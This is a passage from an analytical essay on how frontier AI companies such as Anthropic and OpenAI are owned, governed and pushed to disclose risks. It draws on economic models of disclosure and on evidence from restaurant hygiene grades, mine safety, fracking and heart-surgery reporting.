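Wider ownership may not work because investors cannot be sure that a government will keep its promises. China limits foreign investment and interferes heavily in its companies, and even the United States might seize a company that had become vital to its defence. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to be adopted, not less desirable. He also cites strong demand for American government bonds as evidence that investors still trust the country's financial commitments. This evidence is rather weak, because a bondholder only needs the United States to repay a debt, whereas an investor in AGI needs it not to interfere with a company that might decide a war. The Pentagon has already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain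 risk during a dispute.

Critics who say the model does too little point out that it is close to the status quo and has no specific defence against criminals who misuse AI or a system that escapes human control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules on both, and that a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and its host government, whereas a national project would need only the government's. He concedes that the model would not lead to a pause in AI development, and says people who want one should support a different proposal. He offers the model only for the period before superintelligence, after which he expects governance to need more fundamental changes.

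The complaint about side effects is mostly about fairness. Founders and early investors would make enormous fortunes from work that, in the critics' view, put everyone else's lives at risk. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who followed the rules of the time, and he considers blame a better response. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

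Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy people to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure. But these shareholders would also have a reason to oppose expensive safety rules, which his model relies on the government to impose.

### What would 5% buy?

Suppose a country's pension funds bought 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, the kind it sells to the public. According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders kept about 240 million of these shares after the offering, or roughly 3.2%. On that basis, 5% is about 375 million shares, which would have cost around $31 billion at the offering price.

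The funds would receive 5% of any profits paid out on Class A shares but only about 2.5% of the votes on most matters, because the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote. The founders hold the other 50.1% through a single special share, and they also have the votes from their own Class A shares.

| Holder | Share of Class A profits | Share of votes on most matters |
|---|---|---|
| The pension funds | 5% | 2.5% |
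| The seven founders | about 22% | about 61% |
| All other Class A holders | about 73% | about 36% |

Even if every other outside investor voted with the funds, together they would have about 39% of the votes and lose to the founders. Protos notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, buyers of Class A shares cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". The funds' votes would matter more if the founders disagreed with each other, but the funds would still have no vote on the four directors the Trust chooses.

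The country could not solve this by buying more shares, because the weight of the founders' special share adjusts to stay at 50.1%, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. In a company with one vote per share and no controlling owner, a 5% holder could join with others to win a majority, so management would have a reason to listen to it.

Foreign investors also face US government review when their investments might affect national security. The government can block a purchase that would give a foreigner control, or limit the investor's votes and access to information. The model would work only if the government relaxed these powers over technology it might most want to protect.

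The country can also influence the company without owning any shares. Bostrom notes that it can regulate AI products sold within its borders, press the American government through diplomacy, or, as a last resort, seize a data centre on its territory. Buying shares would mainly give its pensioners part of the profits. That is a substantial benefit if AI takes over much of the economy, but it would not help them stop a model they thought was dangerous.

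### Seats for workers, citizens and experts

Some proposals would share control of a company without requiring anyone to buy shares. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests several ways for AI companies to do this voluntarily. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) instead proposes changing state company law to require a safety committee on the board.

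| Proposal | Who chooses the representatives? | What could they see? | What could they block? | Why would a company agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker directors | Employees | Board papers | Nothing alone; each has one vote | To get advice from people who know the systems, and plan for the long term |
| Employee shares with extra votes | Employees vote for directors themselves | What shareholders see, and what they learn at work | The election of directors, if they have enough votes | To keep a committed workforce |
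| Stakeholder council or citizens' assembly | Not settled; experts and members of the public would take turns | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Nothing, unless the company makes their decisions binding | To win public trust and hand over divisive questions |
| Evaluation jury | Not settled; members would be experts in the relevant field | The results of particular tests | Nothing; it scores how serious a result is | To get help with difficult social judgments |
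| Golden share | An outside organisation acts for itself | Not settled | Specific violations of the company's mission | To make its promises more believable |
| AI safety committee | The usual process for choosing directors | Audits and advice from inside and outside experts | Nothing alone; it makes recommendations to the board | The law would require it |

The idea of worker directors comes mainly from Germany, where employees of the largest companies elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders can usually still win if the board is tied, because the chair they choose has a casting vote. The Collective Intelligence Project cites research linking this system to more long-term investment. That research is relevant to the project's claim that workers resist pressure for quick profits, but it is not evidence that they would make an AI company safer.

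Employees know more about a company's models than any other group outside management. They might notice, for example, that managers had shortened a safety test. But the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that employees may lack information about the wider decision and cannot be relied on to serve the public when they have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's employees had a lot at stake in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman.

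When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created employee shares with ten times the votes of common stock. The Collective Intelligence Project expects employees to gain majority control of Ginkgo's board over time. Anthropic's employees also have special voting shares, but only for limited matters. Ginkgo's method would give a frontier company's staff far more power, but it would give people outside the company no say.

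### What could a citizens' assembly decide?

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, often chosen by lot, to hear evidence and discuss a public question. Belgium has a permanent citizens' council. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that an AI company could set up a similar council of experts and members of the public, and either give it a seat on the board or agree by contract how to treat its decisions.

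A board seat would give the council more information, but not necessarily much power. On a board of seven, a public director would decide the outcome only when the other six were evenly split. Directors must also generally keep the company's secrets, so the public director might see an alarming test result and be unable to tell the council that chose her.

A contract could give the council less information but firmer power over a narrow subject. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks, works roughly like this. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its advice on wider policy. An AI company could likewise let a council settle how its chatbot should discuss elections, but decide for itself whether to release a new model.

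AI companies have tried consulting the public on how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its released models, though the vote did not oblige it to. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views, but said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions. These trials show that a company can turn public opinion into rules for a model, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the public wanted to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

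The golden share is the only one of these ideas that would let a single outside body stop the company. Its holder could step in if the company violated its mission in specified ways. If the agreement named a failed safety test as a violation, for instance, the holder could block the model's release without first winning over the directors. But the Collective Intelligence Project does not say how the holder would learn about the failed test. To be useful, the share would need to come with a right to see the results, and its terms would have to define failure precisely enough that the company could not call the test a success.

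It also suggests that companies jointly own the infrastructure they share. Visa began as a cooperative of the banks that used its network, because its founder, Dee Hock, believed that a credit card system would not work if a single institution owned it. Businesses that depend on an AI model might want a vote on how it develops for similar reasons. Their interests as customers would still differ from those of people who never use the model but could be harmed by it. Visa itself eventually became investor-owned.

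Companies have fairly weak reasons to accept any of this. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that AI needs public trust to succeed and that conventional companies are badly suited to long-term planning. A company losing customers because they distrust it might be persuaded. But a company whose founders have just secured a majority of the votes and whose products are selling well would be giving up control for an uncertain benefit.

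### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen avoid this problem by making their reform compulsory. Securities rules already cover three board committees at listed American companies, which oversee audits, executives' pay and director nominations. Fan and Nguyen want state law to require a fourth at AI start-ups, made up of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. The committee would track the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits.

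They argue that existing arrangements have failed, and cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought it was neglecting their concerns. The departures are good evidence of a serious disagreement inside the company, but the committee might not have resolved it, since the other directors could have rejected its recommendations.

The committee's main advantage would be its access to information. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but members of this committee could order an audit and question outside experts without waiting to hear from the chief executive. Their expertise would help them understand the answers. Anthropic's current committee on safety and risk would be too small, since it has only two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, a power that Fan and Nguyen do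 not propose.

Independence might be hard to achieve. Few people are experts in frontier AI safety, and many of them have worked for the companies they would oversee. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in start-ups, could publish a list of candidates. The list would help companies find qualified people, but it would also give investors' representatives some influence over who appeared qualified. Fan and Nguyen also don't propose a separate electorate, so a company's usual controlling shareholders could still choose the members.

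State law also has limited reach. The rules on a company's board generally come from the state where it is incorporated, which need not be where its staff work. If Delaware required a safety committee and Nevada did not, a company whose board and shareholders disliked the rule could reincorporate in Nevada and keep its offices in San Francisco.

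## Why would a company disclose more than it must?

Most outsiders have very little say through votes or board seats, but outsiders also decide whether to buy a company's products, invest in it, work for it or regulate it. According to a well-known economic argument, pressure from buyers alone should make companies reveal almost everything. That argument does not work well for AI, and the reasons help explain which facts companies volunteer and which they withhold.

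### When silence gives a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing, Grossman in *The Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists call the result unravelling.

Suppose many companies sell similar AI models. Each company knows how safe its own model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. Buyers can't measure safety themselves, so they pay a price equal to the score they expect. A company can prove its score for free but can't lie about it.

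If companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every company stays silent, buyers expect a score of 50 and pay 50. A company with a score of 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes its score, as does every other company above 50. Buyers then know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing too. The average score of the silent companies falls to 12.5, more of them publish, and this continues until only the lowest-scoring companies have no reason to publish. Buyers end up knowing every score even though no law requires disclosure.

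If this worked everywhere, an industry would have little reason to fight mandatory disclosure, because people could already identify its worst firms by their silence. But in 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades.

### What publishing costs, and who pays for safety

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary disclosure* (1983) adds a proprietary cost of disclosure, *c*, to the argument. If companies with scores up to some level *t* stay silent, buyers pay each of them the group's average, *t*/2. A company that publishes gets its full score minus *c*. A company at exactly *t* does equally well either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

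If publishing costs 10, companies with scores below 20 stay silent. A company with a score of 15 would be left with 5 if it published, but buyers pay it 10 if it doesn't. If publishing costs 50, even a company with a perfect score of 100 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 50, which buyers already pay for an average silent company. Every company then stays silent, so buyers can't tell the best from the worst.

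Any company can excuse its silence by saying that disclosure would help its rivals, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is true. But some disclosures would hurt a company more than others. It loses very little by describing how it protects whistleblowers, and perhaps a great deal by describing a new training method. Outsiders should therefore worry more when a company withholds information it could disclose with little harm to itself.

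The argument also assumes that buyers pay for all of a model's safety. A bank that buys a coding model will pay for sound code and for the privacy of its customers' data, but it gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. If buyers pay for only a fraction *w* of each point of safety, the same calculation gives *t* = 2*c*/*w*, so the number of companies that stay silent rises quickly as *w* falls.

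| Cost of publishing | Silent if buyers pay for all the safety | Silent if they pay for half | Silent if they pay for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | Only the worst | Only the worst |
| 5 | Below 10 | Below 20 | Below 50 |
| 10 | Below 20 | Below 40 | Everyone |
| 25 | Below 50 | Everyone | Everyone |
| 50 | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

The argument therefore works best for reliability and privacy, which customers want for themselves, and worst for catastrophic risk, where nearly all the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never bought it. There is also no real scale from 0 to 100. Each company picks many of its own tests, so it can publish the results that make it look good and leave buyers unable to compare companies.

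### Tests that nobody knows about

Silence is also less suspicious if the company may not know the answer. Ronald Dye made this point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose again that publishing is free, but only half the companies have tested their models and buyers can't tell which half. A company with a bad result can stay silent and may be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

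Suppose 100 companies have run the test and 100 have not, and that in each group scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if every company were tested. Let *t* be the price buyers pay a silent company. Tested companies publish if they scored above *t*, so about *t* of them stay silent, with an average score of *t*/2. The untested companies would average 50. The price must equal the average of the whole silent group, so *t* = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*). This makes *t* about 41, so about 41 of the 100 tested companies hide their scores. If nine companies in ten had run the test, *t* would fall to 24.

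Outsiders could learn more if companies only had to list the tests they had run, not the results. Such a list would be especially useful for internal models, since outsiders seldom know which dangers a company's staff have looked for.

A duty to publish results can backfire, though, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Suppose the law requires any company that tests its model to publish the score, and the test costs 5. Buyers then know that a silent company hasn't tested, and they pay it 50. If the company did test, its score could fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it would still receive 50 on average but would have spent 5. It therefore has no reason to test. Without the law, buyers would suspect a silent company of hiding a bad score, and it would have to test and publish to remove that suspicion.

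AI companies also test to learn whether a model works and to find dangerous flaws before their customers do. They have less incentive to run tests that can bring only bad news, such as a search for signs that a model deceives its developers. A company would gain little from finding no such signs and would have to disclose any it found.

Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring tests as well as disclosure of the results. The state laws partly do this, because large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise what they find, but the companies still decide how thoroughly to look for that risk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, includes compulsory testing among five principles for a federal law. Government agencies or government-approved third parties would run the tests, according to Mynavi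 News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### Who rewards openness?

Business customers seem to reward disclosure most. Wan and colleagues classify four of the 13 companies in their transparency index as focused on businesses: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. These four scored an average of 68, while the other nine averaged about 29. A business that builds on a model may have to answer for it to its own customers and lawyers, so it asks questions that someone using a free chatbot doesn't. But the top three companies also train smaller models than the frontier developers do, so they have fewer valuable secrets to protect. Amazon, which competes at a larger scale, scored only 39. For many of the subjects that companies hide most, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency.

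Investors come closest to treating silence as bad news. Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave the company's governance 8 out of 10 but warned that the filing could lower the score to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5. It also said that if the S-1 contained no credible plan for relying on several suppliers after 2029, it would lower another score and investors would keep demanding a discount for the risk. This is unravelling, but on questions that affect the value of the shares. It is harder to show that investors reward a company for protecting strangers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay announced a delay to its next model, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the company, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

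Competition for staff may matter more than competition for customers, because a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures and names no company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

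There is less evidence on insurers. An insurer can demand test results before it covers a company, and can charge more if the company refuses. But it would read those results in private, so the public might learn nothing. Insurers also have little influence over harms they won't cover, and Anthropic has warned that it may not be able to insure itself fully against a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company expects it could be sued for harm its models cause. The risk of lawsuits gives a company a reason to warn people about known dangers, but also a reason to avoid putting suspected ones in writing.

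A company may disclose more than it must in order to influence the next law. By publishing early, it can show lawmakers a working example and hope that they copy it. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the framework as designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. The framework was nominally voluntary, but most of what it covered was already compulsory in California or soon would be elsewhere.

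A company may also hope to avoid stricter rules. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to regulate AI even if the White House resists. One proposal would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the sponsors, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, renewed their call for it on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Compared with a ban, a duty to publish risk assessments looks very acceptable to a company. This doesn't prove that companies support milder rules because they fear a ban, and Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, when Congress was far less likely to act.

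### A promise that became expensive

Companies volunteer promises as well as facts, and a promise can require very little of a company until the company has to keep it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made this commitment, which it removed in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

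Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In his view, the world would be no safer if one careful company stopped while the others sped up. The new version adds "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and then grades itself against. Readers may therefore learn more about the company's precautions than before, even though it now promises less.

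Defenders of the change say an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a strict promise it wouldn't keep. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* accepts that this may be true but argues that Anthropic wouldn't have kept the promise because investors had just put in $30 billion and expected rapid growth. PitchBook calculated that the company's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and a long pause would have made that revenue much harder to reach. Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might now weaken theirs too.

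Anthropic dropped its promise to pause weeks after California gained the power, in January 2026, to fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The promise may never have been enforceable under that law, SB 53, because Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for it, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If other companies do the same, they could make their more ambitious promises only in the document that the state doesn't enforce.

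Anthropic still showed restraint when it dropped its promise to wait. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can behave well without a promise, but outsiders then have nothing to hold it to. Under the old policy, critics could have asked whether an early release of Mythos broke Anthropic's promise, but under the new one the worst result might be a poor grade that Anthropic gave itself.

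### Why ask for a law?

A company may sincerely want a rule that it won't follow alone. Suppose two rivals each have a new model that would earn $100 million a week. If the first company delays release by ten weeks for more testing and the second doesn't, the first forgoes $1 billion in sales and may lose some customers for good. If a law makes both wait and do the testing, each still gives up ten weeks of sales, but neither loses customers to the other. The law therefore costs the first company less than waiting alone would.

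Anthropic warns investors of this problem in its S-1, saying that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no similar limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic had taken the same position in June, in a paper quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. It said it would slow or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions and outsiders could verify them. It argued that otherwise the least cautious developers would catch up and everyone might be less safe.

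Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Amodei wrote in a November essay that it had moved the start of training for its next large model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would apply to Anthropic's rivals too. The wait Anthropic is trying alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that cares about both the danger and losing to its rivals.

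A law can also make restraint believable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the delay. The S-1 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Confirmation from an inspector with a right to see the schedule would be better evidence. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

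OpenAI's support for SB 315 fits the same pattern. It called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and welcomed the national framework that three states were starting to create in practice. A single standard saves OpenAI from meeting several different ones, and rivals that publish less must meet it too. OpenAI supported the bill even though the yearly outside audit will be a real burden on it. But the bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, so it would probably have become law without OpenAI's support.

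### Safety or advantage?

Critics say large companies support rules they can easily meet because smaller competitors can't meet them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Political scientists call this danger regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Tech Trenches argues that a company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank can afford government tests and a three-month wait much more easily than a laboratory still trying to catch up.

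This explanation fits a costly licence better than it fits the state disclosure laws, which place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A small start-up avoids most of those duties. However, a well-funded challenger could face duties under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has given members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the plan behind the bill covers developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a challenger before it had much revenue. That makes sense for safety, because a developer's losses don't make its model less dangerous, but it would also suit an established company.

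The draft differs from what Amodei later told the public. It would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to stop a model, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In his essay, Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Anthropic may have asked for less in private than in public, or it may have changed its mind in between, since one of its policy staff said soon after the draft leaked that the company would revise the part about state laws.

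The two explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence could separate them.

| Evidence | If the company mainly wants safety | If it mainly wants an advantage | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it doesn't yet meet | It supports them | It supports only rules it already meets | Anthropic asks for a 60 to 90-day wait and is trying 14 days |
| Private lobbying | It asks for what it says in public | It asks for weaker or narrower rules | Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the later essay |
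| Help for smaller rivals | It accepts cheaper audits or public funding for them | It opposes anything that lowers their costs | Anthropic's plan leaves out smaller developers; nothing public on subsidies |
| Conduct without a law | It keeps its own precautions | It drops them once they have won it praise | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later delayed a model |

The test on smaller rivals would be especially revealing. If the government offered to pay for a challenger's audits, the public would be just as protected, but established companies would lose their advantage. A company that wanted only safety would have no reason to object. So far, the evidence for Anthropic suggests mixed motives. There is less evidence about OpenAI, because endorsing a popular bill is consistent with either motive.

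Better lobbying records would help. Lobbyists in Washington must report which bills they work on and roughly how much they spend, but not which changes they ask for. The public could compare Anthropic's draft with Amodei's essay only because someone leaked the draft.

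## Has compulsory disclosure changed conduct in other industries?

Buyers give AI companies little reason to reveal catastrophic risks, and the state laws that compel some disclosure are too new to judge by their results, but other industries have had compulsory disclosure for decades. Economists usually study its effects by comparing firms covered by a rule with similar firms that are not, before and after the rule takes effect. Economists attribute any greater improvement among the covered firms to the rule. This method fails if something else affected only one group at about the same time, which probably happened in the most famous case.

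### When customers can see the grade

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of the city's dirtiest restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but customers had not seen the results. From January 1998 restaurants got an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

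Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined restaurants' hygiene inspection scores with tax records and hospital admissions. Compulsory display of grades raised scores by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, those with a B gained 0.7%, and those with a C lost about 1%. Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grades, and scores there still rose by 3.9%. This fits the unravelling argument, but the owners may also have expected display to become compulsory.

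Higher scores might only reflect more lenient inspections, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness. Hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar disorders fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. This figure made the study famous, and officials and commentators elsewhere cited it when debating grades of their own.

The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grades were introduced. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases fell across the region as the outbreak ended. In Orange County, which did not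 grade its restaurants, the reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. When the researchers applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, it produced the same apparent effect. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the model, the effect on hospital admissions was close to zero.

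In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but accept that the difference from the rest of the south is not significant. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The grades would then have to have reduced admissions about as much in counties without them as in Los Angeles, so the eggs are a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, but did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. The grades therefore probably changed where people ate and may have changed how kitchens worked, but nobody has shown that they reduced hospital admissions.

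Hygiene grades can also be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The effect of a score also depends on where people see it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to receive a second.

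### When investors and neighbours apply the pressure

American mining is an unusually clean test of whether it matters where information appears. The federal mine safety agency has published every mine's inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000, but few people visited the site, and adding up the record of a company that owned many mines took some work. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to that year's Dodd-Frank financial reform law. It required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, and to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

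*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% more in the first group, and injuries by 13% more, even though the safety records were already public. Investors seem to be part of the reason. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% around the time it reported an imminent-danger notice to the SEC, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The reaction was stronger than when the same kind of citation appeared only on the mine-safety regulator's website.

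As safety improved, miners produced less per hour, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. The study's main weakness is that the rule followed a disaster, and public anger might have pushed large listed companies to improve even without the rule. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at a 2006 law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that mines owned by listed companies and other mines responded to it in the same way. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, though the accidents behind the 2006 law killed about half as many people.

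Unlike investors and diners, people who live near a gas well usually buy nothing from its operator, which makes them more like the people an AI model might endanger. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and it brings up large amounts of toxic, salty wastewater. From about 2010, many American states required operators to disclose the location and operator of each new well and the chemicals they had used.

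Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied more than 154,000 wells in 16 states and about 325,000 measurements of river and stream water, looking for four salts typical of fracking wastewater. After a state's disclosure rule took effect, concentrations fell by 9% to 14% compared with nearby areas that had no fracking. An earlier version of the paper (2023) put the range at 9% to 17%. The fall was statistically significant for three of the salts but generally not for bromide. Pollution normally peaks three to six months after drilling begins, when a new well brings up the most wastewater, and this peak shrank by 22%. Operators also had fewer spills. They drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from handling the waste more carefully.

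Local pressure seems to have driven the change. The water improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in places where more people protested or volunteered. It also improved more where listed companies owned more of the wells. States chose when to adopt their rules, often during a fierce public argument about fracking that may itself have influenced operators. Bonetti and colleagues checked for this and for other new regulations, and conclude that neither explains the result. They could not trace polluted water to a particular operator, so they can show that an area improved but not which company caused the improvement.

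### Better figures without better conduct

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of patients who had heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then by surgeon as well. Analysts adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that the data don't include. She can therefore lower her reported death rate by turning away the patients who look most likely to die.

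In an invented example, a hospital has 80 moderately ill patients, 2% of whom will die after surgery, and 20 very ill patients, 10% of whom will die with surgery and 20% without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.6 deaths, and its published death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away the very ill, the published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6. Adjusting the published rate for how ill patients are would reduce the temptation to turn them away, but only perfect adjustment would remove it.

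*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoids this problem by following all elderly heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little influence over who arrives at the hospital with one. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations after publication began, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Publication helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but not enough to offset these harms. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

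Other researchers had found large improvements in New York, but they had counted only the patients who received surgery. The main limitation of the more negative result is that its data end in 1994, two years after Pennsylvania's first report. Hospitals that began to improve their care in response might have shown the benefits later.

The Toxics Release Inventory has a more basic problem, because the companies that need to look good supply the numbers themselves. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American factories to report how much of several hundred chemicals they released. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, so investors learned something new from them.

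Reported releases then fell by more than 40% in about a decade, and many people credited the inventory. It is hard to establish how much of that drop reflected cleaner air and water. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company could lower its total by changing its method. There were also no comparable figures from before the law, and other environmental rules became stricter in the same years. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, large reported reductions did not match the monitor readings. The fracking study is more convincing partly because Bonetti and colleagues tested the water instead of relying on drillers' reports.

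### Secrecy with pressure behind it

The chemical and nuclear industries each responded to a disaster by setting up a programme to improve their own conduct. The nuclear operators' programme, which kept its findings secret, seems to have been more effective than the chemical makers' programme, which promised openness.

American chemical makers adopted Responsible Care in 1988. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to sign this code of practice on pollution, safety and communication with the public. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxics inventory to compare members with other chemical companies and found that members reduced their releases more slowly. At the time no outsider had to check whether members followed the code, and the association was not known to have expelled anyone for ignoring it. A company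 could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following the code. The study relies on the same self-reported figures that make the inventory hard to interpret, but this would explain the result only if non-members exaggerated their reductions more than members did.

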